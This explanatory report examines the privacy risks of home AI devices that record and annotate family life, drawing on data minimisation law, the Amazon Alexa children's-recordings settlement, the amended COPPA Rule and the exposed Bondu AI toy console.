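# AI systems that record and annotate family life: privacy risks and data minimisation

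## Household logs, privacy and data minimisation: the basic ideas

A household log is a stored, dated record of what a device in a home picked up, such as a spoken command, a clip of someone crossing the hall, or a child's question to a toy. Speakers, cameras, doorbells, baby monitors, toys and glasses all produce these logs. With many of these products, software or a paid worker now also annotates the recordings by adding labels, descriptions and summaries. Data minimisation, a long-standing rule in data protection law, requires that the personal data a company gathers be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose.

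The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported in *Your household smart products must respect your privacy* (2025) that four in five people in Britain own at least one smart product. Its *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) says that 70% of UK households have a connected television. For the United States, Axios reported in *AI moves into family life* (July 2026) that 81% of parents in a hospital's survey had used AI for parenting tasks and that 64% of teenagers use chatbots, though neither figure counts devices that record a room. Axios also described a more relevant change in design, from older speakers that waited for a command to newer assistants that can remember conversations, infer a household's patterns and adapt to each member of the family.

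### One evening, from sensor to profile

The family in this example is invented, and its equipment is a composite. Ruth and Owen live with their nine-year-old daughter, Nell. Their kitchen has a speaker and a camera, both connected to an assistant on Owen's account. At ten past six, while Owen is still on his way home, Nell tells her mother that the teacher made her read aloud and the other children laughed. She asks Ruth not to tell anyone. At a quarter to seven Owen comes in, and the couple quarrel about a credit card bill. At half past seven a neighbour, Piotr, drops by and mentions that he hasn't had a drink since his operation.

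The device's microphone and camera run all the time. It holds a few seconds of audio and video in its own memory, checks them for a wake word or a moving figure, and then overwrites them. Engineers call this on-device processing because the analysis happens on hardware in the home, not on a company's servers. As long as the device does nothing else with the recordings, nobody learns anything new about the family from them.

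The next step is a trigger. Nell and Piotr set off the camera by walking into view. Their quarrel sets off the speaker by accident, because one of them shouts a word that resembles the wake word. Even without a recording, the trigger produces a timestamped record (people in the kitchen, 18:45, loud voices), which Owen can see on his phone and the company can see on its servers. European regulators addressed such mistakes in their 2021 guidelines on voice assistants. According to the summary in Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants*, a company that becomes aware of an accidental recording must either confirm that it has a legal basis for keeping it or delete it immediately. The difficulty is that somebody has to notice the recording first.

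The recording goes to the company's servers, including voices, faces, tone and anything else in shot. Owen can play it, as can anyone with his password and any employee or contractor to whom the company gives access. Ruth can't play it because the account isn't hers. Piotr is a bystander, someone recorded by a device he neither owns nor controls, and he doesn't know the clip exists.

Speech recognition software then turns the sound into a transcript and labels each line with the likely speaker. People who could listen to the recording can read the transcript much faster. In this case, the software drops the "n't" from Piotr's sentence and, because it has no sample of his voice, attributes the line to Owen. The log now contains a statement by Owen, who has never had an operation, that he has had a drink since his operation.

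The assistant then adds the tags "school", "upset", "argument", "money", "alcohol" and "health". A tag adds a judgement about what kind of event took place, and any program with access to the log can sort by it without processing the audio. At nine o'clock the assistant sends Owen a daily summary, which lists that Nell was upset about reading aloud at school, that Ruth and Owen argued about money, and that Owen discussed drinking after surgery with a visitor. Owen learns from it why Nell was upset, even though Ruth kept her promise to Nell not to tell him.

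Over some months, the summaries feed a long-term profile. It describes Nell as an anxious reader, the couple as short of money and prone to quarrel on weekday evenings, and Owen as a surgical patient who drinks. No one said that the quarrels fall on weekdays; the software found the pattern by combining summaries from many days. The assistant can draw on the profile when it answers anyone in the house, and the company can use it wherever the law and its own terms allow. Transcripts, tags, summaries and profiles are all derived data, meaning data produced from a recording. If Owen deletes the clip, they remain unless the company's deletion tool also removes them.

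### Why annotation changes the risk

A camera that records round the clock produces 8,760 hours of video a year. Watching it all would take three years at eight hours a day, so in practice nobody does, which gives the people recorded some protection. Annotation removes that protection. At three sentences a day, a year of summaries comes to about 1,100 sentences, which someone could read in an hour or two, or search for the word "argument" in a second.

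The privacy risk of household logs comes from what can be inferred from them, as well as from their scale. The privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, compared data to a food chain, in which analysts derive higher-order data from lower-order data. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, whose analysts used shopping records to work out which customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that if people expect strict rules for facts about pregnancy, those rules should also apply to the purchases of vitamins and toiletries that reveal it. Companies usually defend such inferences by saying that they held the underlying records lawfully, but on her argument that is not enough. By the same reasoning, the rules for facts about a child's anxiety should apply to a kitchen recording from which software can infer it.

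Some derived labels also have no independent meaning. Heart disease exists whether or not an analyst predicts it, but "Rural everlasting", another of Nissenbaum's examples, is a category that data brokers made up for older, less educated rural people with little money. A household assistant could just as easily sort homes into "high-conflict" and "low-conflict". Because a company invented those categories, Owen would have nothing to check his home's label against, whereas he can check a faulty transcript against the clip.

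Errors matter more when they are written as sentences about people, because the false line in Owen's profile looks like any other line, whereas a listener can hear that a recording is muffled. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, write that systems draw wrong inferences about a person because the systems are inaccurate and because several people often share one device or account. Such sharing is normal in a family home. The consequences they list range from embarrassment to the unfair denial of opportunities. European law obliges companies to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, but that remedy works best for people who can see the log. Owen may spot the invented operation, but if the software had recorded a false statement about Piotr, he would have had no screen on which to find it.

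### What data minimisation requires

The standard wording of data minimisation comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. This duty falls on the data controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. In the kitchen, the controller is mainly the company, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity.

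Biega and Finck examine the three parts separately, and the parts are in tension with one another. Suppose Owen wants the camera only to know that Nell has come home from school.

Relevance excludes data with no bearing on the purpose, such as Piotr's operation. Biega and Finck give the example of a shop that asks for a full date of birth to recommend products. They say the date is normally irrelevant to recommendations, so the shop probably wants it for something else.

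The remaining data must be necessary, which means the controller has to identify the smallest amount that does the job. Here a single entry ("Nell, 15:40") would be enough, so a video of the kitchen goes too far. The word "necessary" is somewhat stricter than the wording of the EU's earlier Data Protection Directive (1995), which required only that data not be "excessive".

Making data adequate for its purpose can require collecting more of it. If the camera keeps mistaking Nell for a school friend, its entries are not good enough for the purpose, and fixing them may take more pictures of Nell. Biega and Finck make the same point about groups underrepresented in training data, since a system may need additional data about them to treat them fairly. Minimisation therefore means collecting as little data as the purpose allows, which may be more than the system already collects.

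What data a controller needs depends on its purpose, which is subject to the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b). The rule requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars later processing that is incompatible with them. In Biega and Finck's example, a shop that took an address for billing may not use it to recommend products by location. The EU's former joint body of national regulators considered "improving user experience" too vague a purpose, and in 2014 the Dutch authority objected to "the provision of the Google service" for the same reason. In 2021 the Belgian authority found against a school that had emailed parents with every address visible, because the school could have informed parents without showing them one another's addresses.

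Biega and Finck nevertheless doubt that the duty to name a purpose restrains companies much, because a good lawyer can replace a vague phrase with a precise one without changing the processing. In a household log, a company has no business keeping the quarrel if its stated purpose is to answer spoken requests, but if the purpose is to give the family a searchable record of its day, the quarrel is part of what Owen bought. Necessity still has some force in the second case, since one can ask whether the company needs the video once it has the text, or whether a record of the family's day has to include the neighbour's words. But these questions concern only small parts of a very large collection, whose size the company set when it wrote the purpose.

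Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), lets a controller keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics. A company's retention period is how long it actually keeps data. When European regulators examined voice assistants in 2021, some had no set retention period. According to Lexgo, they stored personal data by default for an undefined time and relied on users to delete it. In an annotated log, the clip, the transcript, the summary and the profile each need their own purpose and deletion date. There is often no reason to keep a clip once there is an accurate transcript.

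Data minimisation is older than the GDPR. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted the first internationally agreed privacy principles. Their collection limitation principle, kept unchanged in a later revision, *The OECD Privacy Framework* (OECD, 2013), begins "There should be limits to the collection of personal data" but does not specify those limits. Under a separate paragraph, data should be relevant to their purposes. European law later combined the two ideas and added necessity. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), the United States developed similar principles in the 1970s but applied them seriously only to government and credit reporting, and has since legislated sector by sector, with COPPA covering online services that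 collect data from young children.

Critics have long argued that data minimisation is incompatible with modern data analysis, which gets its value from collecting and reusing large amounts of data. Two legal scholars whom Biega and Finck cite, Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, concluded that big data and connected devices would force lawmakers to abandon purpose limitation. Biega and Finck respond with evidence from computer science. In personalised search, translation, image recognition and recommendation, each additional batch of data improves the results by less than the one before, so many systems could run on far less data than they collect. They caution that a small average loss in performance can hide a large one for particular people or groups. Their evidence comes mostly from online services and doesn't establish how little data a camera or a speaker needs. Some researchers have tried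 to define that minimum mathematically.

Smart home products have lagged behind the data minimisation rule. The ICO now expects their makers to collect only what is "strictly necessary" and to switch protective settings on by default. Its June 2026 announcement quoted Andrew Laughlin of the consumer group Which?, whose investigations had for years found many connected products collecting far more data than they needed. Members of the public who took part in the ICO's *IoT citizen jury report* had the same overwhelming impression, though they had not measured what the products collected.

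### Security, anonymisation and consent are different things

Security protects data that a company already holds. The OECD principles and the GDPR both treat it as a separate duty from minimisation, yet companies often answer questions about what they collect by describing their encryption. A controller can meet the security duty while ignoring minimisation, for example by encrypting recordings of Ruth and Owen's quarrels that it had no need to make. Minimisation, however, does improve security, because recordings that were never made cannot be stolen.

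Anonymisation, which removes the link between data and a person, also begins after collection. Biega and Finck describe perfect anonymisation as often infeasible. According to CMS's summary, *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*, the European guidelines advise developers to check that the process really makes a voice unidentifiable. Anonymisation is harder in a home because so few people live there. Even with names removed, a log entry such as "child, kitchen, upset about reading" still points to Nell.

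Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR still apply after a person consents, so a company still may not collect data it doesn't need. Consent can, however, allow a company to use data for a new purpose, and Biega and Finck criticise companies for using it to get round purpose limitation. They also doubt that people know what they are accepting. In British research from 2019, acceptance of websites funded by advertising fell from 63% to 36% once researchers explained how the advertising used personal data. In a household, one person may click "I agree" on a device that also records everyone else.

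### Contextual integrity and the child's remark

Minimisation concerns how much data a controller holds and for what purpose. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is more useful for explaining why Nell would feel betrayed. Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy if, and only if, it breaks the legitimate norms of its setting. Medicine, school, friendship and family life each have their own norms. A full description of a flow specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Such conditions include consent, confidentiality, payment and a judge's warrant.

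| Parameter | Nell tells her mother | The log carries the remark onward |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Nell | The device and the company behind it |
| Recipient | Ruth | Owen, the company and anyone with access to the account |
| Subject | Nell | Nell |
| Type of information | A worry about school | A transcript, two tags and a line in a profile |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Automatic, without Nell's knowledge |

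The remark is the same, but four of the five parameters have changed. Deciding whether each change is wrong takes more thought. Nissenbaum (2013) lists the expectation that parents closely monitor their children's academic performance as an example of a norm, so there is some case for Owen as a recipient. Few people would object if Ruth had decided that he ought to know. It seems wrong, though, that the system automatically reported something said in confidence without anyone deciding that it should. The company is harder to defend as a recipient, because no ordinary norm of family life supports telling a manufacturer about a nine-year-old's embarrassment.

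The theory allows some new flows of information. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then asks whose interests the new practice serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. Her main example is medicine. Patients who fear that their secrets will be passed on may lie to their doctors or stay away, and medicine then fails at its purpose. Families plausibly work in a similar way, because parents can help only with troubles their child is willing to mention.

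Contextual integrity and data minimisation can conflict. Nissenbaum rejects the equation of privacy with secrecy or data minimisation. She asks whether a flow of information is appropriate, and a large flow can be. Nell breaks no norm by telling her grandmother everything in an hour-long video call, but sending the single word "anxious" to an insurer does break one. Nissenbaum concedes that her theory has a gap. Raw signals, such as the output of a motion detector, seem to have no meaning, so no social norm attaches to them, yet software can derive meaningful facts from them. Minimisation covers part of that gap because it applies to any data about an identifiable person, whether or not anyone has worked out what the data reveal.

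### The kinds of harm

Five kinds of harm recur in homes that keep logs. The most familiar is exposure, when recordings or derived data reach people who should not have them. The ICO's *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?*, its guidance for makers of connected devices, mentions fraud after a hack and burglary after a breach of a smart lock. Exposure can also happen without a crime, as when an employee plays Ruth and Owen's quarrel as part of their job.

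Unwanted inference happens when software works out something that nobody chose to disclose, such as the state of the family's finances. It can cause harm whether or not the inference is correct. The ICO considers that children may be especially susceptible to psychological harm from information that reveals their preferences and personalities. Purpose limitation exists to prevent another harm, reuse, in which a company collects Nell's voice to answer her questions and later uses it to train a product or sell advertising.

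Loss of control inside the family gets less attention because privacy law is usually framed around one user and one company. The ICO notes that people who don't have an account, or aren't a product's main user, may struggle to find out what happens to their information, make choices about it or exercise their rights. Ruth is in that position in her own kitchen. Owen may never have wanted the power, but he can replay what she said in an argument, and she has no way to replay his side.

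The last harm is changed behaviour. The ICO warns of a "chilling effect", meaning that people who distrust their devices leave the smart features switched off and lose a convenience. It would be worse for a family if a child began hiding her worries. Once Nell learns how her father found out about the reading, she may talk about her next worry only in a room without a microphone, or not mention it at all. The ICO's warning does not cover this reaction, and only research with families can show how often children react this way.

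## Amazon Alexa and children's voice recordings kept without limit

The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a child's recording from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, Amazon removed the audio but kept the transcript on its servers. The department filed the complaint in May 2023 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled the same day, so no court tested the evidence.

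### What Alexa stored

Amazon sells Alexa mainly through its Echo speakers. When an Echo detects its wake word, it begins recording in two formats, an audio file and a text file, and then answers the request. In May 2018 Amazon launched versions for children, including the Echo Dot Kids Edition speaker and two services, FreeTime on Alexa and FreeTime Unlimited, which offered parental controls, audiobooks, games and jokes.

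To use Alexa's services for children, a parent created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender, which Amazon linked to the parent's own profile. More than 800,000 children under 13 had a profile by the time of the complaint. Amazon connected each child's audio and text files to the profile using persistent identifiers, codes that let a company recognise the same user over time. It also saved whatever children told Alexa to remember.

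By default, Amazon kept all of this indefinitely, even if the child had stopped using the profile years before. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first formally demanded information, Amazon let users choose to delete recordings automatically after three or 18 months, but indefinite retention remained the default.

When parents deleted a recording, the "play" control and the written text disappeared from the screen, so they had good reason to think the deletion had worked. But Amazon kept the transcripts in other data stores and continued using them to improve its products. According to the government, this was still happening in May 2019, when Amazon told The Intercept (2019) that its Alexa products for children complied with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

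Amazon had similar trouble with location data from the Alexa phone app. According to the Department of Justice, the company discovered in February 2018 that it was failing to delete some of this data on request, wrongly considered the problem fixed that October, and kept finding new deletion errors until early 2022. Employees regularly used the undeleted data to improve Alexa. This suggests that the company had lost track of copies of the data rather than decided to ignore parents. Keeping data longer and letting more teams use it creates more copies that a deletion tool has to find.

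Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees also had access to Alexa users' voice recordings, and about half of them had no business need for it. Many didn't work on Alexa products. Amazon's own "least permission" policy prohibited this unneeded access. The complaint gives no number for how many employees listened to the recordings.

### Why Amazon kept children's speech

Amazon told the government that it kept children's recordings to respond to their commands, to let parents review the recordings, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The first reason justifies very little retention, since Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request.

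The second reason is stronger. In its statement on the settlement, Amazon said that it wanted to give parents "insight into their children's use of Alexa", so it kept recordings until parents chose to delete them, and that parents could choose not to save recordings at all. Tessa Gorman, then acting US attorney in Seattle, accepted that some parents might be delighted to have the recordings for sentimental reasons. But she said in the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* that this had to be the parent's choice and not Amazon's. Gorman disagreed with Amazon's default, which treated a parent who did nothing as having chosen to keep the recordings.

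The third reason was the commercially valuable one, because speech recognition software is trained on recorded speech paired with the correct words. Children's speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults, so software trained mostly on adults is likely to misunderstand them. Hundreds of thousands of children talking to a speaker at home gave Amazon the examples it needed. The FTC called these recordings a valuable data set for training Alexa and developing new products.

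The adequacy part of data minimisation gives Amazon some support for keeping some recordings for a limited time, since an assistant that can't understand children serves them badly. But Amazon could have trained its software on a sample of recordings from families who had agreed, and then deleted the sample. Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that COPPA did not let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The government's lawyers asserted that improving Alexa did not require indefinite retention, but they didn't say what period would have been reasonable, and because the case settled, no judge had to decide.

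### Breaches and penalty

Most of the detailed duties under COPPA are in the FTC's COPPA Rule. The government alleged three breaches of the Rule.

| Amazon's alleged conduct | Section of the Rule | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Kept children's recordings indefinitely by default | 312.10 | Keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose of collecting it |
| Kept transcripts after parents deleted the recordings | 312.6 | Let parents have their child's information deleted at any time |
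| Gave parents an incomplete and untruthful account of deletion | 312.4 | Give parents clear and complete notice |

The third breach also affects consent, because the Rule requires companies to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting anything. Amazon asked for consent, but the government alleged that parents gave it based on a notice that misdescribed what deletion did.

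Amazon also kept adults' recordings forever by default, but the government charged it with excessive retention only for children's recordings. COPPA limits retention. For adults, the government had to rely on the FTC Act, a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it focused on Amazon's broken promises about deletion. The complaint mentions the 30,000 employees but does not list their access among the COPPA violations.

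Amazon paid a civil penalty of $25 million. That comes to at most $31 for each child profile, or about 35 minutes of revenue for a company that, according to the complaint, took in more than $380 billion a year. The other terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon had to:

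- find child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months and delete the children's personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asked to keep it or the child came back;
- delete recordings, transcripts and location data whenever a user or parent asked;
- stop using deleted data to create or improve any "data product", a term that covers models, derived data and inferences;
- publish its purposes for collecting voice data and explain how to delete them;
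- run a privacy programme for location data for 20 years.

The order has two gaps. It doesn't limit how long Amazon can keep recordings from a profile that is still in use, so if a child talks to Alexa every week from age four to twelve and her parents do nothing, Amazon can still accumulate eight years of her recordings. It also expressly allows Amazon to keep using any data product it made before deleting the data behind it. A parent can remove a recording from Amazon's servers but cannot undo its effect on the speech model or on any inference Amazon had already drawn from it. A stricter order could have required Amazon to retrain its models without the recordings it should not have kept.

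### The amended COPPA Rule

The FTC revised its rules less than two years later in the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The amendments took effect in June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

The retention section of the amended COPPA Rule now explicitly bars companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely. The FTC considers that the old wording already prohibited this, but critics worried that companies could read it otherwise because it set no time limits. A company must also publish a written retention policy that states why it collects children's data, why its business needs to keep them and when it will delete them. Newby, Razmazma and colleagues, in *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, advise companies that "for as long as necessary" is not an acceptable timeframe. They cite an earlier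 case against Kurbo, in which the FTC objected to the company keeping children's data for three years without a purpose that justified it.

The new section still gives companies some flexibility. Several companies and trade groups asked to keep some data permanently, such as game scores or the contents of a lifetime subscription. The FTC refused, but said that a company with a business need could keep data for a set time after the child last used the service. That period does not begin while a child keeps using a speaker every day. The company would still have to show that it needed her old recordings, but a fixed deadline counted from the date of each recording would have been much easier to enforce.

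Companies also have considerable freedom to choose the purposes for which they collect and keep children's data. The FTC proposed banning retention for any "secondary purpose", then dropped the phrase because it had caused confusion. It explained that a company may collect children's data for several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses them all. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had suggested allowing retention only for as long as was necessary and proportionate to provide the service the child or parent requested. That wording would have made it hard to justify keeping a child's request for a joke in order to train a speech model. The FTC declined, saying the Rule's other limits were enough. Biega and Finck's doubt about how far a duty to name purposes restrains companies therefore applies here too.

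One of those other limits, in section 312.7, applies when data is collected. A company may not make a child's participation in an activity depend on the child disclosing more personal information than is reasonably necessary for it. The FTC reads this as an outright prohibition that applies even if a parent has consented to the extra collection. Section 312.7 is COPPA's closest equivalent to the European duty of data minimisation.

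The amended Rule also allows a company to collect a recording of a child's voice without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, shares it with nobody and deletes it immediately afterwards. The FTC had followed this policy since 2017 and has now written it into the Rule. Amazon's children's service could not have relied on the exception, because Amazon stored the recordings and tied them to a profile.

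#### Consent and AI training

Companies now need a parent's separate consent before they disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said in its commentary that disclosure to train or develop artificial intelligence is not integral. A toy company that wants to pass children's conversations to an outside AI developer for training must therefore ask parents for separate consent, and it can't refuse service to a child whose parents say no.

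This would not have changed much in the Alexa case, because Amazon used its customers' recordings to train its own software and so did not disclose them to a third party. Such a company needs only the ordinary parental consent to collection and use, provided its notice lists training as a purpose. The distinction between internal use and disclosure most benefits the largest technology companies, which make both the speaker and the model.

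Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, identified three further questions that the FTC's commentary left open: whether the consent requirement covers training on data collected before the amendments, what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training, and how the duty to delete applies to training data. The Amazon order had settled the second question in Amazon's favour for models it had already built, but an order binds only its parties.

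The law protects derived data unevenly. The government treated Alexa's transcripts as personal information because Amazon stored them with a persistent identifier. The amended Rule adds voiceprints, which software can use to recognise a speaker, to the list of personal information. The FTC first proposed to include any "data derived from voice data" but dropped the phrase after companies objected that it was too broad. It also declined to say that information inferred about a child is personal information in general, and said that such information cannot count if it is inferred from sources other than the child. That leaves some doubt about whether the Rule covers a label such as "anxious" that software attaches to a child after analysing her voice.

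### When the device belongs to an adult

Nell, the nine-year-old in the invented family, has no child profile and talks near a speaker that her father registered for the household. COPPA applies to an online service that is directed to children under 13 or whose operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. A general-purpose kitchen speaker or security camera is not directed to children, and the FTC agrees that offering some content suitable for children does not change that. The COPPA charge against Amazon therefore covered only the Echo Dot Kids Edition and the FreeTime services.

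It is harder to settle whether a company has actual knowledge that it is recording a child. It does if Owen creates a profile for Nell and enters her birth date. Otherwise, a company that never asks who is speaking may be able to record her for years without the knowledge that would make COPPA apply. Annotation weakens that defence, because a company whose software has written "child upset about reading aloud at school" in a daily summary would struggle to argue that it did not know a child was present. But the Rule does not define actual knowledge, and it is unclear whether a label that no employee has read would count.

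COPPA regulates what companies collect from children, so it does not cover information about a child that comes from somebody else, such as Ruth telling the assistant that Nell is anxious. It is less clear whether the law covers video of Nell crossing the kitchen, because the images come from her but she never uses the device.

Regulators pursue services with many adult users. MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026) reported an August 2026 agreement to settle charges that TikTok had let children under 13 bypass a "Kids Mode" that would have restricted data collection. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that in September a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier agreement between TikTok and the FTC. These cases involve an app that a child uses on purpose, so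 they offer little guidance about a child who happens to be in the room with a recording device.

A speaker could tell children from adults only by analysing everyone's voice, and a stored voiceprint is itself personal information under the amended Rule. The FTC tried to ease this problem for age checks in general with a policy statement in February 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the agency will not take action against certain services that collect children's data without parental consent solely to verify age. These services must use the data for nothing else and delete them promptly. The policy covers general-audience services only if they already know that they have users under 13, so it gives speaker makers no particular reason to find out whether children use their devices.

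European law avoids the threshold because the GDPR's minimisation duty applies to a company's recordings of people of any age, whoever the product is for. But it does not solve the problem of separating one person's data from another's, which the media scholar Veronica Barassi raised with the ICO in 2018. *Children 'need protection' from AI home tech* (Goldsmiths, University of London, 2018) reports her argument that public debate had concentrated on smart toys and children's assistants and neglected devices for adults that children also encounter. Such devices collect what she called "home life data", a mix of family data, household data and contextual details in which children's information becomes intertwined with adults' profiles. Companies' terms and conditions refer only to "personal data", as if each record belonged to one individual.

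Suppose Ruth and Owen's quarrel had been about whether they could afford a reading tutor for Nell. The recording would contain their finances and Nell's difficulties in the same sentences. If they asked the company to delete Nell's data, it would have to either erase part of her parents' conversation or decide which words were about her. A profile based on many such evenings would be even harder to divide. COPPA's definition of personal information includes facts about parents that a company collects from their child and combines with an identifier, but it has no equivalent for facts about a child that a company collects from her parents.

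Barassi's argument is mainly conceptual. She did not show what companies did with the mixed data, and she said that outsiders did not know what the companies' algorithms were doing with it. The Alexa complaint later confirmed one part of her account, that Amazon linked each child's profile to a parent's, but it did not cover what Amazon inferred about the household as a whole.

### Alexa+ and the end of "do not send"

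Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on generative AI, in February 2025. The following month it withdrew a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had been available on a few Echo models in the United States. With the setting on, the speaker turned a request into text inside the home and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon told customers that its new AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud servers.

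Users could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, an option the company had already described in its 2023 statement. That setting lets the audio leave the house and relies on Amazon to delete it afterwards, whereas the on-device processing setting had kept a child's voice and any background sound from reaching the company at all. According to the government, Amazon repeatedly failed to carry out promised deletions between 2018 and 2022, and parents had no way to check.

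## The Bondu AI toy and its store of children's conversations

In January 2026 two security researchers discovered that anyone with a Google account could read what children had said to Bondu, a soft toy that holds conversations. The toy's maker, also called Bondu, deleted audio recordings automatically, which Amazon did not do by default with Alexa. But Bondu kept the text of every conversation and a profile of each child.

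### How the toy remembers a child

According to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026), Bondu marketed a cuddly toy that "can chat, teach, and play with your child". Joseph Thacker, in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, reports that Bondu used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, large language models, to write the toy's replies. Such a model retains nothing between conversations, so the toy can appear to remember a child only if the company's servers send the model that information each time. Bondu's servers put the child's profile and previous conversations into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it replies. Thacker and his friend and fellow researcher Joel did not work out exactly how the servers did this.

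Suppose Nell, from the invented family, had a Bondu and told it that the other children had laughed at her reading. The servers would store her words as text. The next evening, they would send the model her new remark, her profile and the earlier conversation, and the toy could ask whether her reading had gone better that day. OpenAI or Google would probably also receive all of this, since their models normally run on servers outside the toy company's control.

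Talking toys stored details about children before they used language models. *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie doll, which recorded a child when she pressed its belt buckle. A transcript went to the manufacturer's servers, where software picked the best reply from thousands of scripted lines and stored important details for the doll to mention weeks later. The doll left the market because of privacy concerns. A toy with a language model can respond to anything a child says, so conversations can run longer and cover more subjects, which gives the company more to store.

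### What the console showed

The investigation began when Thacker's neighbour, who had ordered two of the toys for her children, asked him whether they were safe. Joel started looking the next day. After about half an hour he found the address of a console with a Google login button. Logging in with any Google account opened the panel Bondu's staff used to run the service, although the console looked like a portal for parents.

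The panel gave the researchers every transcript of children's conversations with the toy, tens of thousands of sessions in all. Each profile contained a child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes, the names of relatives, the name the child had given the toy, and the objectives the parents had set. The researchers could also see a toy's battery level and rough location, reboot it, and update its internal software. They could not listen through the microphone or change what the toy said during a conversation. A separate flaw let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID.

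Malwarebytes put the total at about 50,000 chats, and the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* put it at more than 50,000. The number of children was probably much smaller, since a child who played once a day for a year would produce 365 chats.

Joel emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 pm on 10 January and contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. He sent the full report at 6:44 pm, and the company took the console offline ten minutes later. By the next day it had fixed both flaws, and its engineers had found a few more. Thacker praised the response and said that Bondu was setting up a programme to reward outsiders who report flaws.

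Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, but this must be a mistake for 2026. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Thacker also says the researchers were trying to reach Bondu over a weekend, and 10 January 2026 was a Saturday. Malwarebytes covered the story on 3 February 2026.

Bondu checked its access logs and found no unauthorised visitors except the two researchers, who said they had looked at no more data than they needed to confirm the fault. The OECD's entry still lists the episode as one in which harm occurred, because the flaw violated children's privacy whatever the company did afterwards. On the evidence, the exposure was serious, but no other outsiders are known to have seen the data, though that relies on Bondu's reading of its own logs.

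### The security fault and the decision to keep everything

Bondu fixed the mistake that had left its console open to strangers, but the fix did not reduce the number of transcripts it stored. Bondu kept the transcripts deliberately, and the toy used old conversations to generate new ones. As far as Thacker could tell, Bondu's privacy policy disclosed the collection, though he doubted that many parents had read it.

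It also did not limit access inside the company. Everyone at Bondu shared the customer support work, so everyone had access to the children's data. Thacker considers this a serious risk because criminals often trick or bribe support staff. It is partly excusable in a small company, where there may be nobody else to answer parents' questions. But if Bondu had deleted transcripts after two weeks, its staff and anyone who used the faulty login could have read only two weeks of conversations.

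Automatically deleting audio was a real protection, and Thacker counted it among the company's "great architectural decisions". A recording contains a child's voice, her tone and whatever her family is saying in the background, and criminals can use a voice sample to imitate someone. But a transcript still reveals most of what a child confides, and software can reuse it directly in a prompt.

The toy industry's public position has the same gap. The Toy Association's *Statement on AI & Internet Connected Toys*, which the American trade body reaffirmed in October 2025, calls data minimisation "central to safeguarding privacy". It praises companies that promptly delete a voice recording once the toy has recognised the request, but doesn't mention the transcript. A company could follow that advice and still keep a transcript of everything a child had said to the toy. COPPA's retention limit,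 however, also applies to transcripts.

### How much a toy needs to keep

Of the reasons for storing conversations, continuity of play is the closest to what parents are paying for. A toy that forgot its own name every morning would disappoint a child, but it needs to remember only the name the child gave it, a few of the child's favourite things, and where last night's story stopped. These would fit in a few lines of notes, which the software could rewrite after each session before deleting the transcript. The notes could include the child's age rather than a birth date, and leave out relatives' names until the child mentions them. The toy itself could store the notes and delete them a month or two after the child stops playing with it.

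Notes, like other derived data, can contain mistaken inferences. "Likes whales" is harmless, but "afraid of her father's temper" is a judgement that the software may have got wrong. A company that uses notes would therefore have to limit them to play and let parents see and correct them.

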